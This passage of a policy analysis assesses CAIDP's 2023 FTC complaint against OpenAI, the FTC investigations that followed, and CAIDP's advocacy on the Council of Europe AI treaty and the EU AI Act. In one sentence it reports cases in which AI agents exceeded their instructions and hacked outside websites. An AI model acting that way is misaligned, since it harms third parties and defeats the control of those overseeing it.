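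The argument is plausible for the OECD Principles, which the US government endorsed in 2019, but much less so for the Universal Guidelines. More than 300 experts and 70 organisations had endorsed the Guidelines, but they were a civil society text that Rotenberg had helped to write. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC looked for public policy in formal sources such as statutes and court decisions. CAIDP also described both texts elsewhere in the complaint as "emerging norms", which is hard to reconcile with calling them established.

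Even if the FTC had accepted both texts, it could not have relied mainly on them, because under the FTC Act public policy "may not serve as a primary basis" for finding a practice unfair. The FTC would still have had to find injury, though the principles could have supported that finding. CAIDP quoted the limit on public policy in a footnote, but wrote in the main text that the FTC "is expected to consider" such policies, when the statute only permits it to.

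The law firm O'Melveny noted in *Advocacy Group Files Complaint Urging FTC to Halt GPT-4* (2023) that CAIDP alleged violations of Section 5, of the FTC's AI guidance and of emerging governance norms. Only Section 5 is binding law. The guidance describes how the agency thinks about AI, and a company can depart from it without breaking the law.

### The benefits CAIDP left out

The complaint's biggest gap is on the benefits of GPT-4. CAIDP quoted the legal test twice, including the part about benefits, but never applied it. CAIDP had no reason to avoid the subject, since Hickok and Rotenberg had acknowledged in their open letter that AI offered "a wide range of opportunities and benefits".

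An outside group does not need to prove its whole case to justify an investigation, and the FTC could have studied the benefits itself. But CAIDP also asked the agency to halt sales. To do that on grounds of unfairness, the FTC would have had to weigh fraud, bias and loss of privacy against the product's value to programmers, students and people who write in a second language. It would also have had to consider whether a narrower order could prevent most of the harm while preserving more of that value.

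### The remedies

CAIDP asked the FTC to take six specific steps, along with any other relief it thought appropriate:

1. Halt further commercial deployment of GPT by OpenAI.
2. Require an independent assessment of GPT products before any future deployment.
3. Require OpenAI to comply with the FTC's AI guidance before deploying GPT further.
4. Require independent assessment throughout the life of a GPT system.
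5. Set up a public system for reporting incidents involving GPT-4.
6. Begin making rules with baseline standards for the whole generative AI market.

Together these would have been close to a licensing system, like the testing of new medicines that CAIDP mentioned as a precedent. Congress had not created such a system for AI, but the FTC had imposed severe remedies on individual companies. In settlements in 2021 and 2022, which CAIDP lists on its case page, the FTC made a photo app and a company that had improperly collected children's data destroy algorithms built with that data. Those orders dealt with specific past misconduct. Requiring approval for every future GPT model would have been a far larger step, and easier to defend as a new statute than as an application of Section 5.

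### The FTC's demand for records

OpenAI did not immediately respond when The NonProfit Times asked it about the complaint for the article *NPO Files FTC Complaint Vs. GPT-4, Claims Public Safety Threat*. CAIDP later told the FTC that it had "not even received an acknowledgement" and asked whether an investigation was under way.

On 10 July 2023 CAIDP filed a supplement with new evidence. Three days later, newspapers reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for information similar to a subpoena. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied publicly that the company would work with the FTC and was confident that it followed the law. In November CAIDP filed a second supplement of 37 pages on enforcement by foreign regulators and new problems with ChatGPT. CAIDP urged the FTC to finish the investigation and order safeguards.

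CAIDP maintains that the demand "closely traces the main issues and concerns" in its complaint and first supplement. The two did overlap. The law firm Akin Gump reported in *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023) that the FTC was examining privacy, data security and deception about risks of harm to consumers. The agency asked how OpenAI trained its models and assessed their risks, and CAIDP had raised both subjects in March.

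The FTC's emphasis differed from CAIDP's, however. In *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*, lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit found the agency's focus on OpenAI's marketing striking. The FTC wanted the company's advertisements, its public statements about accuracy, its disclosures of limitations, and any research on how consumers understood its products. These records would help show whether OpenAI had itself misled people, which was the weak point in CAIDP's argument about hallucinations. The FTC also singled out harm to people's reputations, which CAIDP had not raised in the March complaint.

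The timing does not show whether CAIDP influenced the FTC. CAIDP filed its first supplement three days before newspapers reported the FTC's detailed demand to OpenAI, which was probably too late to shape it. The March complaint came early enough, but by July the FTC had many other reasons to look at ChatGPT. For instance, Italy's data protection authority had announced an order against OpenAI the day after CAIDP filed. CAIDP may have helped draw the FTC's attention to OpenAI, and it gave the staff a convenient collection of evidence. Showing that it caused the investigation would require a statement or internal record from the FTC.

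### Where the investigation stands

The FTC does not appear to have announced any charges, settlement or closure in the 2023 investigation. It has ordered none of CAIDP's six remedies against OpenAI, which went on releasing GPT models. The agency usually keeps investigations confidential, so it may still have this one open or may have quietly dropped it.

In October 2024 EPIC, Rotenberg's former organisation, filed its own complaint without waiting for the outcome. *In re OpenAI* (2024) accused OpenAI of breaking Section 5 directly and of giving other companies the means to break it. The second accusation offered a legal route, which CAIDP had not developed, for addressing harms that OpenAI's customers cause with its models.

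That route became harder in July 2025, when the Trump administration directed the FTC to review every investigation begun under President Biden. The directive aimed to ensure that none would "advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation" (quoted in Holland & Knight, 2026). The review covered the OpenAI investigation, but the FTC has not disclosed what it decided. Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025) noted that more than a dozen final orders and similar measures were also open to revision.

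The first order the FTC set aside was against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. It did so on 22 December 2025 without a request from the company, which was unusual, according to Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026). CFO Dive reported that the commissioners decided the original case against Rytr had not met the requirements of the FTC Act. The decision weakened CAIDP's arguments about phishing and disinformation, which also blamed the maker of a tool for what its users might do. It did less damage to a case about OpenAI's own marketing or its handling of private data.

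The FTC continued to scrutinise OpenAI. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they protect people who use chatbots as companions, particularly children. A year later it confirmed a new investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. CBS News reports in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) that the agency had opened the investigation that summer. On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the agency wants documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and plans to make senior executives testify. Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC".

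A Republican FTC is using its consumer protection powers to investigate the safety of advanced AI, and its chair, Andrew Ferguson, believes that companies should not release unsafe systems. This is the best evidence so far that CAIDP chose a workable law. But the investigation seems to have a more recent cause than CAIDP's complaint. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) links it to cases in which AI agents exceeded their instructions and hacked outside websites. CAIDP had warned of unpredictable behaviour in 2023, but no public evidence connects its complaint to the investigation.

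### Google Buzz and Facebook

Rotenberg had good reason to expect more from the FTC. At EPIC he had complained to the agency about Google Buzz, a social network that Google added to its email service in February 2010. Buzz could reveal the people a user emailed most often. Google settled with the FTC 13 months after the launch and agreed to set up a privacy programme and accept outside audits for 20 years. The FTC mentioned EPIC's complaint when it announced the settlement.

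EPIC and other groups had also complained in December 2009 that Facebook was making public some information its users had chosen to keep private. Facebook settled in November 2011 on similar terms. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over FTC allegations that it had broken the resulting order. A complaint that leads to an order can therefore matter long afterwards, because the FTC can seek heavy penalties if the company breaks the order.

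The Google and Facebook cases were easier than the one against OpenAI because both companies had made promises about personal information that the FTC could compare with their conduct. CAIDP had no equally clear broken promise. It also wanted to stop a product line, whereas Google and Facebook could stay in business under supervision. The precedents show that the FTC sometimes acts on a campaigner's complaint, but they offer less support for halting GPT.

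In August 2023, CAIDP filed a complaint about the video-calling company Zoom, a target closer to those in the earlier cases. Customers had just protested against terms of service that seemed to let Zoom train AI on their calls. Zoom was already subject to an FTC order over its privacy and security practices, so the agency could judge it against existing commitments.

### The move towards the states

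State law has become more important to CAIDP because it has gotten so little from the federal regulator. In 2025 it wrote a letter opposing federal preemption, in which Congress would override state AI laws. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Many state officials and campaign groups had fought the moratorium, so the vote is weak evidence of CAIDP's influence.

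States can also enforce their own consumer protection laws, many of which resemble Section 5. A coalition of state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI by June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). On the day the FTC sent its October demands, eight states sued the company, alleging that it had misled users about its chatbot's safety.

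In July 2026 CAIDP filed a court brief supporting California's training data law, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used. CAIDP had objected in its 2023 complaint that OpenAI kept this information about GPT-4 secret. The FTC would have had to prove under Section 5 that the secrecy was deceptive or unfair, whereas California only has to show that a developer failed to publish the summary.

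## Advocacy on the Council of Europe AI treaty and the EU AI Act

In the United States, CAIDP had to rely on a consumer protection law that Congress wrote long before chatbots existed. Meanwhile, European governments were drafting new law on AI, and CAIDP tried to shape two of the texts, the Council of Europe's AI treaty and the EU AI Act. The Council of Europe is separate from the EU and has 46 member states, including all 27 EU countries. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights.

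### How the two texts bind

A treaty legally binds only the states that ratify it, meaning that they formally accept its obligations. Signing it only expresses an intent to ratify. Companies usually have no duties under a treaty until a state imposes them through its own law. An EU regulation such as the AI Act applies directly in every member state and can impose duties on companies without national legislation.

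Suppose a bank uses AI software to assess loan applicants. The AI Act imposes duties on the bank and the software's developer, and a regulator can fine them for a breach. The AI treaty imposes duties on the government, which may have to ensure that a rejected applicant can contest the decision. If the government does nothing, the applicant cannot sue the bank under the treaty.

### What the treaty requires

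The Council of Europe (2024) opened the treaty for signature on 5 September 2024. The treaty contains seven principles, including equality, privacy, transparency and accountability. States must "adopt or maintain" measures that put them into effect, so a country whose laws already do this may not have to change anything. People must be able to complain to an authority when an AI system violates their human rights, and must get enough information to contest its decisions. States must also have a process for assessing AI's risks to human rights and democracy, and an independent body that checks compliance.

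The treaty's enforcement between states is weak. Each government reports on its progress to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. There are no fines, governments settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and a state can leave with a little over three months' notice. The treaty creates no new human rights, but Hoxtell points out that national judges and the European Court of Human Rights could use it to interpret existing ones.

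### Outside the drafting group

CAIDP took part in the negotiations as an observer. Observers could attend plenary meetings and comment on drafts, but only member states could vote. CAIDP signed AlgorithmWatch's *Battle in Strasbourg*, a joint statement by civil society groups observing the talks. It had earlier worked with the preparatory committee that studied the idea of a treaty from 2019 to 2021. In comments that appear in its *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), CAIDP supported a legally binding instrument with a strong emphasis on transparency and redress.

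The committee recommended a binding treaty, but CAIDP deserves little credit for that. The committee had already favoured one in December 2020, when CAIDP was five months old, and a public consultation in 2021 found broad support for the idea.

In January 2023 the negotiating governments gave the drafting to a group made up only of states. CAIDP, AlgorithmWatch, Global Partners Digital and Fair Trials protested. Hickok, Rotenberg and their colleague Karine Caunes also wrote "The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy", which appears in CAIDP's *Commentaries*. Governments wanted to work quickly and stop leaks, according to Hoxtell, although the committee's mandate called for meaningful participation by civil society. Observers still received drafts, but had little time to respond and often repeated their written comments aloud in plenary to make sure delegates noticed them.

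CAIDP therefore had to persuade governments from outside the negotiating room. Officials told Hoxtell that civil society's arguments affected their positions and some of the wording, particularly in the treaty's explanatory report. They were describing civil society as a whole, so it is hard to tell what any one group achieved.

### Private companies

The hardest argument was over whether the treaty should cover companies. The United States, backed by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, would accept binding rules only for public authorities and their contractors. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted the treaty to cover all companies by default but let states exempt them.

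CAIDP campaigned against any exemption and wrote a letter opposing one in January 2024. Three American technology industry groups then wrote to Antony Blinken, the secretary of state at the time. *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024), from the software industry association SIIA, urged him to reject binding standards for private industry. SIIA described it as a response to CAIDP's "competing letter". This is good evidence that opponents took CAIDP seriously, but not that any government changed its mind.

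In March CAIDP helped to organise a larger appeal. DARE network's *Open letter to Council of Europe’s AI Convention negotiators* names CAIDP as one of four initiators, with AlgorithmWatch, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the conference of NGOs at the Council of Europe. About 100 organisations signed. ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024) asked governments to make the treaty cover the public and private sectors "equally" and warned that a "hollowed-out" treaty would give people little protection.

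Article 3 of the Council of Europe treaty treats public authorities and private companies differently. The whole treaty applies to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a state must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to these companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

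The declarations so far show how much this choice matters. Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to companies, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures" without saying what they are. The rest of Ukraine's declaration mostly repeats the wording of Article 3.

In his May 2026 presentation in Toronto, Rotenberg said that NGOs had "successfully fought to keep private sector AI systems within the scope" of the treaty. This is literally true, because a state that ratifies the treaty cannot ignore private AI altogether, but it would mislead listeners who took it to mean that companies must meet the same standards as governments. CAIDP had asked for that and did not get it. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reported at the time that even the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national parliamentarians, regretted the unequal treatment. Caunes, who led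 CAIDP's European branch, urged ministers to adopt the Assembly's recommendations, but the final treaty still let states choose whether to hold companies to the same standards.

It is also doubtful how much credit NGOs, including CAIDP, deserve for keeping private companies in the treaty. Hoxtell credits the European Commission, which resisted American demands to leave companies out. Hoxtell's seven interviewees included a Commission representative, so this account may overstate the Commission's role. But the Commission had the backing of a bloc with many votes, and it had a strong motive because the AI Act already covered companies. NGOs may have strengthened its resolve, but no public document appears to show that they, or CAIDP in particular, decided the outcome.

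### National security

CAIDP and its allies also opposed a blanket exemption for national security. In September 2023, civil society groups proposed that the treaty either leave national security out of its text or treat it as a ground for limiting rights only when the limit was authorized by law, necessary and proportionate.

The EU was CAIDP's main obstacle on national security, though it was its strongest ally on having the treaty cover companies. The United States wanted the treaty to cover national security, reasoning that governments that abuse human rights would then find it harder to join. EU governments refused because they regard security as a national matter, and they had already insisted on an exemption for it in the AI Act.

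The final text excludes national defence entirely. States also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, "with the understanding" that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Hoxtell counts that phrase as a victory for civil society, relying on an interview with a civil society representative. The victory is small because the phrase mostly restates duties that governments already have, and the oversight bodies that the treaty requires need not check whether an intelligence agency meets them.

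### Prohibitions

The treaty does not ban any use of AI. Each state must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could make this assessment, decide that no ban is needed and still comply with the treaty.

The treaty's duty to consider a ban falls far short of the Universal Guidelines, which contain two outright prohibitions, and of CAIDP's campaign for a ban on facial surveillance. Rotenberg had faulted the OECD for its reluctance to prohibit AI technologies, and the same criticism applies to the treaty. He nevertheless calls it the most important milestone in international AI governance since the OECD Principles, because it is binding. That is a real advance, but a binding duty to consider a ban may protect people less than a clear prohibition in national law.

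Civil society did better on impact assessments. According to Hoxtell, it helped secure the Article 16 requirement that states provide for assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. CAIDP had wanted such assessments since the Universal Guidelines, but so had many of the other groups involved.

### Why governments wanted flexibility

Governments had a serious case for a loose text. A treaty with strict rules might have attracted only countries that already had them. American negotiators could not promise to regulate private companies while Congress was still debating whether to do so. The treaty also had to accommodate other countries' different legal systems. Many EU governments, including France and Germany, preferred wide membership to an ambitious text. They gave up little at home, because the AI Act would bind their companies anyway. A treaty of general principles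 is also less likely to become obsolete as the technology changes.

Critics thought the treaty conceded too much. Mina Narayanan, an analyst at Georgetown University, told GZERO Media that it was "light on details". AlgorithmWatch warned that leaving companies out would send a dangerous signal. The critics' case has grown stronger because the largest concession went to the United States, which signed in September 2024 but has not ratified the treaty. Hoxtell considers ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. The compromise may still work with Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, which also wanted flexibility and have signed.

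### The campaign for ratification

CAIDP chose to promote the treaty rather than reject the compromise. It launched a campaign called AI Treaty Now, wrote to governments urging them to sign and ratify the treaty, and gives countries a point in its Index for endorsing it. This strategy is defensible if states later strengthen the treaty or choose to apply it fully to companies, as the Parliamentary Assembly urged them to do.

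The campaign shows little sign of a mass following. CAIDP's *Endorse the AI Treaty!* includes praise from the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the president of the International Bar Association, among others, but its "Public Endorsements" section contains only ten blank placeholders for a name, affiliation and country.

The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 20 states and the EU as signatories on 23 October 2026. Albania was the most recent to sign, in June. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, which it did on 15 May 2026.

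The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, before it enters into force. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member. At least four more are needed. Even if four governments ratified in December 2026, a waiting period of at least three months would delay the start until 1 April 2027.

CAIDP has overstated this progress. A 2025 article by its staff said the treaty was already in force, when no state had ratified it. Wahl confirms in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that a year after the treaty opened for signature, it still needed five ratifications to enter into force. In May 2026 Rotenberg counted 45 signatories, which probably means 18 states plus the EU's 27 members. That count has some basis, since the EU signed on its members' behalf, but it is confusing because those 27 countries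 have not signed individually and cannot supply 27 ratifications.

Rotenberg also told his Toronto audience that the treaty was open to all countries. The Council of Europe's page on the drafting committee has a similar statement, but Article 30 allows only member states, the EU and countries that took part in the negotiations to sign now. Others must wait until the treaty is in force and then be invited, which requires the unanimous consent of the existing parties. South Korea, for instance, cannot yet sign because it took no part in the drafting.

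### What CAIDP wanted from the AI Act

Under its declaration on private companies, the EU will meet its treaty duties regarding private companies by enforcing the AI Act. The treaty's strength in the EU therefore depends largely on how strong the Act is.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. It also has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. A company that breaks one of the bans can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover.

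CAIDP commented on the proposal on 28 July 2021. It had already made one of its clearest demands, a ban on biometric mass surveillance, which is the large-scale tracking of people by their faces or other physical features. On 3 March 2021, according to its list of statements, it supported a European citizens' initiative for such a ban. It later campaigned for a ban on facial surveillance and other mass biometric identification. Its research for the Index had found that facial surveillance was the most controversial application of AI.

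The Act contains a narrower ban. Police may not use AI to identify people in public places in real time, except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, stop an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, they normally need permission from a court or an independent authority. They may search recorded footage under less strict rules. The Act comes closer to CAIDP's goal by banning anyone from building a facial recognition database by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras.

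CAIDP was one of many groups campaigning on live identification by police. The Commission's first proposal already restricted the practice. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 to ban it completely, after years of pressure from a broad coalition of digital rights groups. National governments then restored the exceptions.

The Act goes beyond the Universal Guidelines by restricting social scoring by companies as well as governments. It is narrower than the Guidelines, however, in prohibiting a score only when it leads to unjustified treatment or to harm in an unrelated setting.

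CAIDP had less success on migration. In December 2022 it endorsed the joint statement "The EU AI Act Must Protect People on the Move". The adopted Act classes AI lie detectors and risk assessments of migrants as high-risk, so authorities may use them if they follow the rules.

### Assessments and general-purpose models

The Universal Guidelines call for every institution to assess an AI system before deploying it. The Act requires an assessment of effects on fundamental rights only from public bodies, companies that provide public services, and firms that use high-risk AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The bank in the earlier example would have to carry one out and notify a regulator. The Guidelines' drafters wanted institutions to abandon a system if the assessment found a substantial risk, but the Act does not require the bank to do so.

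The remedies in CAIDP's FTC complaint are the best guide to what it wants for general-purpose models. The Act requires developers to document their models and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the authorities. These requirements resemble CAIDP's remedies, but the Act does not generally require an independent assessor's approval before release, and it does not make incident reports public.

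In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can meet these legal duties. The code was an obvious place to press for independent assessment, yet none of the titles in CAIDP's list of statements, which runs to October 2025, mentions it. In his presentation, Rotenberg mentions the code only in passing, and favourably, when he refers to EU member states "implementing the Codes of Practice". That is slightly wrong, since developers sign and follow the code.

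### Loosening the Act

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The main one would delay the rules for high-risk AI by up to 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. The Commission said member states had been slow to prepare and companies needed time to adapt, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). Another change would give companies with systems already on the market by August 2026 until February 2027 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. EU negotiators reached a deal on changes to the Act in May 2026.

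Such a delay matters more to the rejected loan applicant than a change to the treaty would. Credit scoring is one of the high-risk uses, and a critic told Euronews that under the proposals someone could be denied a loan because of a biased model without knowing it. The delay would also lengthen the wait that Ursula Pachl, a member of CAIDP's board, objected to in 2023.

CAIDP has said little publicly about the changes. In Toronto that month, Rotenberg called the Act "the global benchmark" and asked how effectively the EU would enforce it against large technology companies. In his slides, he did not mention the proposed delays. None of the 2026 commentaries that CAIDP lists has a title about them.

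### Do the rules hold back innovation?

Supporters of the changes argue that the Act burdens European companies. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that "layers of rigid rules" often held back start-ups and small businesses, according to TahawulTech. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay but also asked the EU to raise the threshold of computing power above which a general-purpose model faces the strictest duties.

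The American industry groups had made a related objection to the treaty in 2024, telling Blinken that binding rules would give authority over American companies to "an unelected European body" and might conflict with the voluntary commitments that AI developers had made to the White House. This overstated the danger, since the United States could decline to ratify and the treaty would have left it to write its own rules for companies. Businesses in the negotiations were much less worried. Their attendance at plenary meetings fell considerably after the July 2023 draft because, Hoxtell reports, they saw early on that the treaty would create no new direct obligations for them.

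The objection has more force against the AI Act. Documentation, testing and legal advice cost money, and a small company has fewer people to do the work than Google does. CAIDP answers that there is no need to choose between regulation and innovation. Rotenberg made that argument with Okezue Bell in a 2023 article for The Hill, and told his Toronto audience that the top countries in the Index show that "robust governance and innovation can coexist".

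The Index cannot prove that, because none of its 12 questions measures innovation. The United States and China, which lead in developing AI, rank well below the top tier, but this does not prove that regulation slows innovation either, since both have advantages in money, talent and market size that have little to do with AI law. CAIDP would have a stronger answer if it could show how companies fared before and after a law like the Act applied to them.
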